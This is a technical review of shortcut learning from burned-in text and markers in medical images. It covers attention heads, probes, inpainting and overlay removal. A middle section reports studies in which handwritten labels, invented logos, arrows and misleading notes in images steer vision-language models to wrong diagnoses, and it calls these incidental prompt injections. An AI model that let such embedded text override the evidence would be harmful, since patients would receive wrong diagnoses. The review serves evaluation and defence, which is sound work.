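
### Why printed text is easy to detect

Printed text is easy to learn because it has strong contrast, a fixed shape and often a fixed position. Most developers shrink radiographs before training, but these features largely survive. Images in MIMIC-CXR average about 2,500 by 3,500 pixels, while many networks accept only 224 by 224. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so a white letter on a black background may become too blurred to read but remains a bright spot in a dark corner. A faint shadow in the lung differs so little from the surrounding tissue that averaging can erase it.

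Wollek, Hyska and colleagues measured this loss in *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) by training networks on the NIH radiographs at several sizes. The AUC for nodules (small round spots in the lung) was 0.761 at 256 by 256 pixels and 0.803 at 1,024 by 1,024, while the AUC for an enlarged heart barely changed (0.906 and 0.908). On average, the boxes that mark nodules in this dataset cover the area of a square 74 pixels wide in the larger image. At 224 by 224, that square would be 16 pixels wide. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), using newer networks and 816,183 radiographs. Going from 224 to 512 pixels helped most with small or sharp-edged abnormalities and made little difference for large structures.

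Wollek and colleagues suspect that low resolution makes networks more likely to rely on spurious features. At 256 pixels, their network detected nodules much better than chance, but none of its heatmaps for 18 nodules matched the nodule's location. Some heatmaps may have failed only because they were too coarse to outline something so small. The team did not test whether the network relied on letters.

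### One attention head out of 144

Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for text detectors in ViT-Base/16, a vision transformer that divides an image into 196 square patches and represents each as a list of numbers. An extra list, the class token, collects information from the whole image, and the final layer uses it to make the diagnosis.

An attention head is a small unit that moves information between these lists. To update the class token, it works as follows:

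1. It computes a score sᵢ for each patch i, which measures how well the patch matches what the head has learned to look for.
2. It converts the scores into weights, aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), which are all positive and add up to 1. These weights are the head's "attention".
3. It computes a second list of numbers for each patch, the value vector vᵢ, which holds the information the patch could pass on.
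4. It adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, Σ aᵢvᵢ, and the network adds a transformed version of the result to the class token.

ViT-Base/16 has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Muhumuza and Kalenzi calculated the entropy of the attention, −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ, for all 144 heads. The entropy is about 5.28 when a head spreads its attention evenly over 196 patches and 0 when it puts all its attention on one patch. In the first six layers, the average was between 5.0 and 5.2, close to an even spread. Only three heads fell below 3.0, all in layers 7 to 9.

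On the radiograph stamped "D CLINO", one of the three, head 10 in layer 8, put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch in the corner with the text. That is 68 times what the patch would get if attention were spread evenly across the image. No other head in the network put more than 12.4% on one patch.

The researchers then ran 200 images from the COVID-19 collection through the network. They counted an image as affected if the head's average attention to the nine patches in the top left corner was more than twice its average attention to the 36 patches in the centre, where the lungs are. By this measure, 123 of the images (62%) were affected, as were 158 of 200 NIH images (79%). Using the same search, they found a similar head in two other vision transformers, where 88% and 80% of the COVID-19 images were affected.

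In the affected COVID-19 images, the nine corner patches received about 15% of the head's attention on average. The centre received less than 30%, by the definition of an affected image, so more than half must have gone elsewhere. The ratio of corner to centre attention, which averaged 57.5, therefore overstates how much the head concentrated on the corner patches.

The definition also depends only on attention. The paper attributes the split between affected and other images to the presence of text, but does not report checking which images had text in that corner. The corners of affected images had more local contrast but not significantly more edges, which is a little surprising if the difference is text, because letters have many edges.

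### Removing the text from the corner

To test what the head was responding to, Muhumuza and Kalenzi covered the corner with a flat grey square. Attention to the corner rose, apparently because the square stood out from its surroundings. When they inpainted the corner instead, attention to it fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in affected images and stayed about the same in the others (0.99).

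The contents of the corner therefore influence where this head attends. It is less clear that letters in particular matter, since a blank grey square also attracted the head. The researchers describe it as an annotation reader and as a detector of contrast in corners. Part of the rise in lung attention is arithmetic, because the weights add up to 1 and a head that loses attention in one place must gain it elsewhere. The affected images had the most corner attention to lose. A useful control would be to inpaint a high-contrast area that people had confirmed contained no text.

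### A detector learned from ordinary photographs

The network in this search was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and not on radiographs, so the link between hospital text and disease cannot explain why the head developed.

Text is useful for recognising many everyday objects. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) added random strings of characters to 998 photographs and tested 20 networks trained on ImageNet, including a vision transformer. The outputs that responded most to Latin letters included "web site" and "book jacket". The characters were fairly large, so the experiment does not show that these networks would detect a small side marker.

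A network that starts with such detectors may be more likely to learn a text shortcut. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) added a tag of letters to training CT scans that showed a lung mass, then tested the networks on scans where only the healthy cases had the tag. As the share of tagged scans in training rose, the AUC of networks pretrained on ImageNet fell from 0.84 to 0.02, so they almost always rated a healthy scan as more likely to show a mass than a diseased one. The AUC of networks pretrained on medical images fell to 0.22. Both kinds relied heavily on the tag, but the ImageNet networks relied on it more. All the networks were convolutional, so the result may not apply to vision transformers.

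Developers usually adapt a pretrained network to radiographs by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on new images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned all 12 layers on 200 images, and 121 of the 123 affected images (98.4%) remained affected. Updating only the last two layers gave almost the same result, but this could not have changed the head's attention because the head is in layer 8, which comes before the updated layers.

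They attribute the head's persistence to the loss, which does not penalize reading text that correlates with disease. But a head with no influence on the diagnosis would also persist, since changing it would not lower the loss. Two hundred images may be too few to change the head much either way.

### Attending to text and using it

If a classifier uses this head to detect text, switching the head off should change the classifier's diagnoses more often in affected images than in others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested this in two classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned from vision transformers. In one, they also switched off the other two low-entropy heads.

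| Classifier | Heads switched off | Diagnosis changed, affected images | Diagnosis changed, other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes, trained on CheXpert | One | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Five classes, trained on CheXpert | Three | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Pneumonia or not | One | 0.8% | 0.0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the network stores the text signal redundantly, in more heads than they had found, so the remaining heads make up for missing ones.

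*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer's effect increased to compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a different explanation. In the four language models it studied, some later components already opposed an earlier one during normal operation. Weakening the earlier component's signal also weakened this opposition, which looked like compensation. Under either explanation, switching a component off can understate its importance.

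The other possibility is that the classifiers attended to the text without using it. A patch's effect depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) makes this point about language models and recommends measuring the length of the weighted vector. Suppose a corner patch gets 35% of the attention and its value vector has length 0.1, while the others have length 1. The corner patch then adds a vector of length 0.035 to the sum, while the other patches together could add one of length up to 0.65.

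Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found that one head in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet put most of its attention on uninformative background patches, which had unusually small value vectors. Their explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so when a head should add little to the output, it puts its weight on patches with small value vectors. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the patches that receive disproportionate attention in vision transformers tend to lie at the edges of the image, which is also where hospital text usually is.

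This explanation fits the grey square, a featureless patch that attracted the head. It fits less well with the greater contrast in the corners of affected images. But the head could also pass on a lot of information about the text without affecting the output, if the final layer gives that information no weight.

The switching-off experiment is inconclusive, partly because its design made an effect hard to detect. The five-class classifier was trained on Stanford radiographs, while the test images came from a collection with other hospitals' markings, so even a classifier that relied on Stanford's markings might not link "D CLINO" with a disease. The two extra heads were chosen for their low entropy, and neither put more than about 9% of its attention on any one patch, so they may have nothing to do with text. With only 123 affected images and 77 others, the test could have missed a difference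 of several percentage points.

Switching off heads can have a clear effect when a model does use text. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, often identifies an object by a word written on it. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) found heads in the second half of CLIP's layers that attended strongly to text. Switching off a selection of them raised accuracy on photographs with misleading words by up to 22 points and lowered it on ordinary photographs by less than one point. It also restored up to 19 points of the accuracy that a skin-lesion model lost when words were added to its images. Redundancy therefore doesn't always hide a text detector from tests of the output, although Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest it would. Their study is good evidence that a vision transformer can have a head that attends to marks in the corner, but it doesn't show that any diagnosis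 depends on that head.

### An experiment that would decide

Muhumuza and Kalenzi had already made the images for a better test. Inpainting hides the text from every head at once, so other heads cannot make up for the loss. But the researchers report only how inpainting changed the attention, not whether it changed a diagnosis. A full experiment could go like this:

1. Fine-tune one network on radiographs whose text predicts the disease, and another on the same radiographs with the text erased.
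2. Have people record which test images contain text.
3. Compare each network's disease scores before and after inpainting the text, and after inpainting an area of the same size without text.
4. In the network trained with text, replace the output of the suspected heads with their output for the inpainted version of the same image.

If inpainting the text changes the first network's scores much more than the second's, the first network uses the text. In that case, if replacing the heads' output has little effect, other parts of the network must also carry the signal, as the redundancy explanation predicts. If inpainting the text has no more effect than inpainting another area, the network attends to the text without using it.

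Muhumuza and Kalenzi call a comparison like the one in step 1 the definitive experiment for finding out whether fine-tuning preserves the head's behaviour. Without steps 3 and 4, the comparison would not show whether the diagnosis depends on the text.

It would be quicker to measure how much the head adds to the class token. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this for text-detecting heads in five versions of CLIP. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output for text-free images kept most of the protection against misleading words. If the corner-attending head's output hardly changed when text was present, the head would be unlikely to matter.

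### Probes in MedCLIP

Researchers can also look inside a network with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers in one layer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) compares a probe to a thermometer because it measures the layer without changing the network.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest radiographs and medical text. They put a probe after each of the 16 blocks of layers in its convolutional image network and another at the end, and trained all 17 to recognise a disease. They tracked each probe's confidence, the distance between its predicted probability and 0.5. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) had found that planted local marks raise confidence in late layers, while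 diffuse noise raises it in early layers. Pedersen and colleagues therefore expected chest drains, the tubes used to treat a collapsed lung, to affect confidence in late layers.

On NIH images of collapsed lungs, the probes' confidence rose late, from block 13 onwards. It rose whether or not the image showed a drain, so these blocks may just be where the disease itself becomes recognisable. Among images without a collapsed lung, confidence was higher when there was a drain. This is better evidence of a shortcut, but the measure does not show whether the probes had become more confident of disease or of health. The drain labels came from software, which had missed a drain in three of the five images that the team inspected.

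The Spanish PadChest images came from two makes of scanner, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. In the task of recognising a collapsed lung, the probes' confidence rose as early as block 3 and was highest for Imaging Dynamics images without the disease. An early rise suggests that the probes were responding to diffuse noise from the scanner, but the Imaging Dynamics images also have a local mark, a letter R in the corner.

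Either cue would have helped detect a collapsed lung. Only 29 of the 248 training images with a collapsed lung came from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, compared with about half of the other images. By the earlier formula for a single marking, knowing the scanner would give an AUC of 0.69 on the training images. For an enlarged heart, which was about equally common on both scanners, it would give only 0.51. The enlarged-heart task had the same scanners and the same R, and the team saw no sign of a shortcut in its confidence curves. This supports the idea that the probes used something linked to the scanner to detect collapsed lungs, but it does not show whether that was the noise or the letter.

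Depth does not reliably separate them either. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) found that when networks relied on a planted patch, their predictions settled in early layers, even though a patch is a local mark. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adds that a probe can be very accurate while relying on features that only accompany the one it is supposed to detect. Even if a probe uses a shortcut, MedCLIP's own predictions may not depend on it.

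Covering the R and rerunning the same probes would test the letter's effect without removing the scanner's noise. Pasting the R onto Philips images would test the effect of adding it. The test set has only four images of a collapsed lung from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, so most of the evidence would have to come from images without the disease.

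## Vision-language models and text in the image

Vision-language models, such as CLIP and MedCLIP, learn from images together with text. Some, such as GPT-4o, join an image network to a large language model and can answer questions about a picture. Many vision-language models can read text in images because their training images included signs, screenshots and documents. A marking on a clinical image can therefore influence a diagnosis in a second way, through the meaning of its text.

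An ordinary classifier learns a letter as a shape associated with a label, just as it could learn a star. A vision-language model that can read text may treat the word "melanoma" on a photograph as information about the mole, or a note such as "compare with last year" as an instruction. It does not need medical training images that pair the word with the disease, because it has learned the word's meaning from ordinary language.

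The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Balancing the markings across diagnoses removes a learned association, but it does not stop a model from using the meaning of the words. Testing on images from other hospitals is also a poor check for reading, because a diagnosis written on an image is usually right at any hospital. A better test is to replace one word with another in the same handwriting. A network that has only learned to associate ink with cancer should give both versions about the same score, while a model that reads should change its answer to match the word.

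### Does training on reports protect a model?

Training on text might weaken shortcuts, because a radiology report contains many facts, most of them unrelated to the hospital's watermark, while a yes-or-no label contains only one. Palepu and Beam (2022) tested this idea on chest radiographs in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*.

Researchers stamped training images from MIMIC-CXR with symbols, using a different one for each of five findings, such as fluid around the lungs. About 81% of the images received the symbols for the findings the patient had, 9% received the symbols for the findings the patient did not have, and 10% received none. By the earlier formula for a single marking, each symbol alone would predict its finding with an AUC of ½ + (0.81 − 0.09)/2 = 0.86. The hospital alone predicted pneumonia about as well in the pooled Mount Sinai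 and NIH images.

The researchers trained two convolutional networks of the same design. One learned from yes-or-no labels, while the other learned, as CLIP does, to match each radiograph with its own report rather than other patients' reports. To get a diagnosis from the second network, they measured how closely an image matched the average of 50 reports that described only the finding in question. They then fine-tuned both networks on a random 1% of the CheXpert training images, without watermarks.

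The test set was 234 CheXpert images that three radiologists had labelled. In the "helpful" version, every image with a finding carried the symbol for that finding, while in the "misleading" version, only the images without the finding carried it. The table shows the average AUC for the networks trained with watermarks.

| Training | Stage | No watermarks | Helpful watermarks | Misleading watermarks |
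|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Before clean fine-tuning | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Labels | After clean fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports | Before clean fine-tuning | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Reports | After clean fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

After fine-tuning, the network trained on labels still scored almost every image with a misleading symbol higher than the diseased images. The network trained on reports usually scored the diseased images higher. Before fine-tuning, however, its AUC was 0.165, so training on reports had not stopped it from learning the shortcut. The reports name the findings, so a symbol that predicts a finding also helps to match an image with its report. Most of the network's resistance to the symbols appeared only during fine-tuning on clean images.

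That stage treated the two networks' output layers differently. The network trained on reports received a new output layer, which learned only from clean images. The other kept its old output layer, which had already learned to use the symbols, and images without symbols provided little training signal to change it. Giving both networks a new output layer would show how much of the difference in their results came from the reports.

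Palepu and Beam present report training as a partial solution. They note that misleading symbols still caused many errors, and that their symbols were probably tied to disease more strongly than real markings are. Report training may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. For networks trained without watermarks, they describe the report-trained and label-trained versions as comparable after fine-tuning, or the report-trained one as slightly better, but their table lists an AUC of 0.812 for report training and 0.867 for label training.

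Later work gives little reason to expect that vision-language models are generally protected against shortcuts. The probes in MedCLIP showed possible signs of a scanner shortcut, and misleading words in an image cause CLIP to make errors that a network unable to read would not make.

### Ranking the concepts a model relies on

Large multimodal models can also learn associations that involve no reading. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* looks for them by extending TCAV, the concept test described earlier, to thousands of words at once:

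1. A CLIP-type model scores how well each word, such as "tattoo", matches each image in a test collection.
2. The researchers show the images to the model under audit, with a fixed prompt, and record its internal values just before it answers. For each word, a linear regression learns to predict the scores from these values. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form a vector v that represents the word.
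3. They calculate the gradient g, which shows how small changes to the internal values would alter the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant". The word's importance is the average of g · v over the images. A positive result means that moving the internal values in the word's direction makes "malignant" more likely.
4. They repeat the process on resampled images and keep a word only if its p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of words. With 20,000 words, the threshold is 0.0000025.

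The team first checked the method on simple shapes, where they could measure the true effect of each feature. Its scores tracked the true effects for six of eight pairs of features, but failed for left against right and top against bottom. In another test, a feature was associated with one answer in training and the opposite answer in the test images. The method identified the direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, while correlating the feature with the model's answers was right 18% of the time. Correlation could also mislead a hospital that audits a model on its own radiographs, where a side marker may be associated with disease even if the model ignores it.

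In skin images, "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) were among the words that made OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an openly available model, more likely to answer "malignant". The images that best matched these words showed blue or purple surgical ink. The method had detected the ink shortcut but mislabeled it, so a person still has to look at the images.

The team then added four purple dots to generated images of lesion-free skin. On dark skin, the dots raised the probability of "malignant" whether or not the prompt included example images with their diagnoses. On light skin, they raised it only when the prompt had no examples. A shortcut can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the training data. The researchers suggest that ink may have been distributed differently across skin types in the example images.

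The experiment shows that the dots affected the answers, but not why. The models might have mistaken a purple dot on otherwise bare skin for a lesion, or they might have learned to associate surgical ink with cancer. Testing dots in other colours, or ink beside real moles, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

For chest radiographs, the team used 200 normal and 200 abnormal CheXpert images and a related model, OpenFlamingo-4B. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which best matched images with pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut because the wires show that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. Erasing the wires from the same radiographs would directly test whether the model relies on them. Wires and ink need not contain words, so these results are evidence of association but don't show that the models read text.

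The method needs access to a model's internal values, so it cannot be used on commercial models that users can reach only over the internet. For those, researchers have to change the image and compare the answers.

### Handwriting and watermarks on tissue slides

Pathologists often write on the glass slides that hold tissue samples, for example to record a tumour's stage or how many lymph nodes contain cancer. In autumn 2024, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, in *A pen mark is all you need*, tested how such notes affect Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

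The study used slides from 42 patients and three tasks: identifying the stage of a bowel tumour, the number of affected lymph nodes in breast cancer, and the type of mutation in thyroid cancer. Each slide came in three versions, with no label, a correct label or a wrong one in computer-generated handwriting. Every model received each version three times.

In another experiment, the models had to choose which of five organs a cancer came from. The team added the logo of an invented "National Ovarian Cancer Center" or "National Prostate Cancer Center" to 30 slides of ovarian and prostate cancer. The first row below is calculated from the results for the separate tasks.

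| Text on the slide | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handwriting | 44% correct | 61% | 43% |
| Correct handwriting | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong handwriting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No logo | 30% | 43% | 18% |
| Logo of the right centre | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Logo of the wrong centre | 9% | 7% | 0% |

None of the three models gave a correct answer when the handwritten label was wrong. Correct labels in the same handwriting raised accuracy, so the answers depended on the content of the labels and not just on the presence of handwriting.

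Clusmann and colleagues suggest that the models exploited correlations in their training data. This could partly explain the effect of the handwriting, since the models may have seen annotated slides before. It is a poor explanation for the effect of the logos, because the centres do not exist, so the models cannot have learned from any hospital's images to connect their logos with a disease. The models must have used the names or the drawings of organs in the logos.

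The study calls these labels incidental prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that gives a model instructions its user did not intend. But a label such as "T4" gives information about the tumour rather than an instruction, and the models relied on it over the tissue. Pathologists' notes are usually right, so relying on them is often sensible. However, a model that copies a note adds nothing to it, repeats any mistake in it, and gets inflated scores on slides that carry the answer.

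Slides with pen marks are common. The team checked 3,795 slides in a public cancer archive and found pen marks on an average of 11.6%, ranging from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. At five German institutions, 18.1% of slides had pen marks, and two-thirds of those, or about one in eight of all slides, contained readable text.

Text printed by the recording machine can also provide useful answers. *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4o identified an abnormal direction of the heart's electrical activity from the angle printed on the recording, without analysing the waveform. The angle is valid evidence because it comes from the patient's heartbeat, but the example gives little indication of whether GPT-4o could interpret a recording without it.

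### Warnings, arrows and text beside the image

Clusmann and colleagues found that telling models to ignore the writing did not produce a statistically significant improvement in accuracy on slides with misleading text. They repeated all their queries with an instruction to focus only on the tissue, because labels and watermarks could be misleading. Accuracy rose from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed at 0% for GPT-4o. The team had also asked the models to flag suspicious cases, but incorrect handwritten text clearly increased the number of flags only in the mutation task.

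A warning worked better in a newer model, although the misleading text was in the prompt rather than the image. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) took 73 chest radiographs that GPT-5.5 had diagnosed correctly from the image alone and added a preliminary note that suggested a different finding. The model changed 76.7% of its answers, and 41.1% when the prompt told it to prefer the image if the image and the note disagreed. An instruction that only named the image as the main evidence had no clear effect. The wording of the warning, the model and the location of the text all differ from the slide study, so it is unclear which of them made the warning more effective.

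The same benchmark tested arrows drawn on the radiographs. Across ten models, an arrow pointing away from the disease changed an average of 61.7% of the answers that had been right without it, and even an arrow pointing at the disease changed 42.4%. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, which change easily. The models chose among 12 options, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time, and their accuracy without arrows ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%.

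When a misplaced arrow changed an answer, the new answer was the finding that the radiologist had meant the arrow to suggest only 16.5% of the time. A random choice among the 11 wrong options would match that finding 9% of the time. When a misleading note changed an answer, the new answer was the suggested finding 85.3% of the time. The notes therefore steered answers toward the suggested finding much more than the arrows did, though Lee and colleagues caution that the arrows may have been a less specific hint.

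Text supplied with an image can outweigh the image almost completely. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chest radiograph was normal. When they replaced the patient's report with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%. When they replaced the radiograph instead, both models still scored 82%. Erasing text from the pixels would not prevent this, because the models read the report separately from the image.

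Studies of deliberate attacks, including *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026), have found that text in a medical image can override what the scan shows, and that warnings in the prompt only partly protect against this.

### Models that ignore the image

A model can also reach a diagnosis without using the anatomy or the markings, by guessing from the wording of the question or always giving the same answer. Editing the text in the image would then not change the diagnosis, and an auditor could mistake this for robustness.

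Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether models use the image by keeping the question and replacing the radiograph with another patient's. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new patient had the opposite diagnosis and 13.6% when the diagnosis was the same, so the diagnosis had little effect on its answers. Both models scored lower on the full set of 2,548 questions (47.9% and 46.6%) than a medical language model that received no images (55.3%).

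Models can score well on some question sets without using the image. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that SlideChat, a pathology model, answered 74.82% of multiple-choice questions correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it. Its base language model scored only 43.52% without the slide. SlideChat had therefore gained about 31 points by learning associations from its training questions and answers, with the cues in the questions rather than the image.

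In *MedQA-MM*, 13 model configurations averaged 62.63% on six sets of medical questions when given the images and 53.96% without them. The difference of about nine points may not all come from anatomy, because some of the images contain readable text or added annotations.

Swapping whole images cannot show whether a model bases its diagnosis on the anatomy or on text in the image. A model that reads the diagnosis from text in the corner of a radiograph would change its answer along with the picture, and would appear to be using the image properly. To distinguish the two, an auditor would need to change the text and the anatomy separately.

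## Removing text and markings before training

A network cannot learn to rely on a marking that is missing from its training images, so erasing overlays is the most direct defence against this kind of shortcut. Developers have to find the overlay, replace its pixels, and check that the edited image no longer reveals that it was there. Replacing the pixels causes the most trouble, because the repaired patch can give the network as much information as the original marking.

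### Finding the overlay

The DICOM header has an optional field called Burned In Annotation. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association's *DICOM PS3.3 2026c* (2026) defines it as indicating whether the image contains enough burned-in text to identify the patient and the date. A radiograph with an R, the word "PORTABLE" and a technologist's initials can therefore correctly have the value "NO".

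"NO" can also mean that someone has already edited the image. Under the privacy rules in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), software that erases identifying text from the pixels must set the field to "NO", even if it leaves black boxes behind. Images marked "NO" therefore still need to be searched, although "YES" is a useful warning.

Some files store text and drawn marks in a separate layer. Software can delete this layer without changing the pixels, and should do so before exporting the image, because exporting can write the text and marks into the pixels.

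Other text always appears in the same part of the screen. Ultrasound machines print their settings around the fan-shaped picture, so software can keep the fan and black out the rest. In a fetal ultrasound study, Mikolaj and colleagues located the fan with a colour and brightness threshold, kept the largest connected area and filled its holes. The text and calipers inside the fan were always yellow in their training images, so they used a second threshold to select yellow pixels, then widened the selection slightly to join neighbouring pieces. This method takes little computation and needs no training, but it would miss white calipers.

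Character recognition software, which locates areas that look like text and then transcribes them, works on any colour. Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring AI-based System Design for Pixel-level Protected Health Information Detection in Medical Images*, compared several ways of combining these steps. In one of their best systems, a detector trained on 6,000 images with simulated text located each line, the free program EasyOCR read it, and GPT-4o checked whether it identified the patient. On 1,000 test images with invented patient details, this system missed about 30 of 1,550 identifying items, while Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, missed 1,082.

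Locating text is the most important step in removing shortcuts, because software can erase a word without reading it. When GPT-4o did the whole job alone, it did not return the coordinates a program would need to erase the text. *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines* tested large models that made only 3 to 5 errors per 100 words, fewer than EasyOCR, but this more accurate reading did not make them consistently better at finding patient details.

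Character recognition is weakest on very short text, and it is not designed to detect calipers, which are not text. Truong and colleagues had to lower one of EasyOCR's thresholds to stop it from missing single letters such as L and R. An object detector trained on the markers themselves avoids these problems because it treats each marker as an object.

Researchers built such a detector for chest radiographs in 2022. They drew rectangles around the markers and written labels in 2,581 images from public collections and a Portuguese hospital, then used these to train and test a YOLOv3 network. The network divides each image into a grid and predicts, for each cell, whether a marker is there and how its box differs in size from a few templates. The template sizes come from grouping the hand-drawn rectangles, so they fit the shapes of real markers.

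Filice and Frantz trained a similar detector for lead letters on 1,018 limb radiographs. In 292 new images from the same hospital, it found 289 of 290 letters and made one false detection. The detector used images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, while their ordinary classifier used 256 by 256. Even the ordinary classifier gave the correct side for two images whose letters the researchers had considered too cut off to read. Erasing most of a letter may therefore not stop a network from using it.

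### Cropping and covering

Cropping is the simplest way to remove a mark near the edge of an image, and it adds no synthetic pixels, but it cannot remove calipers from the middle of an organ. Truong and colleagues cropped NIH chest radiographs to the centre to remove the side markers before adding their own test text. Cropping also discards anatomy and enlarges what remains, which is why the cropped photographs in the surgical ink study were a poor guide to the effect of ink.

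Covering the mark with a black or grey box keeps the rest of the image intact. NEMA requires privacy software to change the stored pixel values, because viewing software may not display a black shape that is only laid on top. Solid boxes remain common. *MedRealMM* (2026), a collection of Chinese online consultations, uses black rectangles instead of blurring. The rectangles are safer for privacy because software can sometimes reverse a blur.

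### Telea's inpainting rule

A widely used classical inpainting method, published by Alexandru Telea in 2004, starts with the missing pixels at the edge of the hole and works inwards. Each missing pixel p gets the brightness

I(p) = Σ w(p,q) [I(q) + ∇I(q) · (p − q)] / Σ w(p,q),

where the sums run over the known pixels q within a small radius of p. I(q) is the brightness of a neighbour, and ∇I(q) is its gradient, the rate at which brightness changes around it. The term in square brackets is the neighbour's prediction for p, obtained by continuing its own slope as far as p. The weight w(p,q) is larger for neighbours that are close to p and for those that lie straight across the edge of the hole. Once p has a value, it counts as known and helps to fill the next pixel.

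Suppose a letter at the right-hand edge of an image covers the last two pixels of a row, and the three pixels before it have brightnesses of 30, 40 and 52. To keep the arithmetic short, we use only the two nearest pixels to the left, weight each by 1 divided by its squared distance, and take each slope as the change from the pixel on its left.

1. The nearest neighbour has a brightness of 52 and a slope of 12, so it predicts 52 + 12 = 64, with a weight of 1.
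2. The next has a brightness of 40 and a slope of 10. It is two pixels away, so it predicts 40 + 2 × 10 = 60, with a weight of ¼.
3. The first missing pixel becomes (64 + ¼ × 60) / 1.25 = 63.2.
4. The second missing pixel uses this estimate. The new pixel predicts 63.2 + 11.2 = 74.4 and the pixel of brightness 52 predicts 52 + 2 × 12 = 76, which gives (74.4 + ¼ × 76) / 1.25, or about 74.7.

Without the gradient term, the first missing pixel would be 49.6, darker than its nearest neighbour even though the row is getting brighter. The rule continues gradual changes well, but it cannot recover what the letter hid. If the letter had covered a small dark cyst, the rule would still fill the two pixels with 63.2 and 74.7.

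The hole also has to include the soft edges of the letters. If its outline misses the outermost bright pixels, the rule treats them as tissue and spreads their brightness inwards. To remove coloured annotations from ultrasound images, *Combining Bayesian and Deep Learning Methods for the Delineation of the Fan* (2021) replaced every coloured pixel with a random shade of grey before running Telea's method, so that no colour could leak into the hole.

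### Learned inpainting

A neural network can learn from other images what tissue usually looks like. In *From Redaction to Restoration*, Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026) compared Telea's rule with Stable Diffusion 2, a general image generator not retrained on medical images. They stamped invented patient details on 29,876 scans and compared the repaired areas with the originals. The generator's typical brightness error was slightly smaller (25 against 28), but Telea's rule scored higher on structural similarity (0.96 against 0.83, where 1 means identical). The generator may have added plausible fine detail that was not in the original.

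Kline and colleagues also found that a network could still tell CT, MRI, ultrasound and X-ray images apart almost perfectly after repair with any of the methods. That task is too easy to show whether the repairs preserved the edge of a small lesion, and the researchers acknowledge that real clinical tasks may be harder.

Training on pairs of real images, with and without marks, gives a network better information about what lies under a mark. *Automated Removal of Caliper Annotations from Thyroid Ultrasound Images*, from 2026, describes a network trained on thyroid images saved before and after the calipers were placed. The network is a U-Net, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it, with "skip connections" that carry fine detail from the input to the output. Those connections could also carry the calipers, so the researchers added gates that learn to suppress the calipers. The training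 loss combines squared brightness error with structural similarity. The network restored the images more accurately than the alternatives, and visual inspection found no loss of diagnostic information. The restored images could still contain traces of the calipers that another network could detect.

*Blind Inpainting with Object-aware Discrimination for Artificial Marker Removal* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses one network to find markers and fill in the areas they cover. One branch estimates which pixels belong to a marker, and the other estimates the image without markers. The output uses the second branch's pixels where the first has found a marker and the original pixels elsewhere. During training, an object detector searches the output for markers or their remnants, and the network learns to leave nothing that the detector can find.

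Scores for the whole picture are misleading because most of the picture never needed repair, which lowers the average error. In their results on thyroid images, the average squared error was 2.6 over the whole image but 103 inside the marked areas, or roughly 1.6 and 10 brightness levels per pixel.

### Six methods on fetal ultrasound

Mikolaj and colleagues tested whether removal improves their classifier of fetal planes (head, abdomen, femur and "other"). They trained one set of networks on the unaltered images, all of which had overlays, and six more on images treated in different ways:

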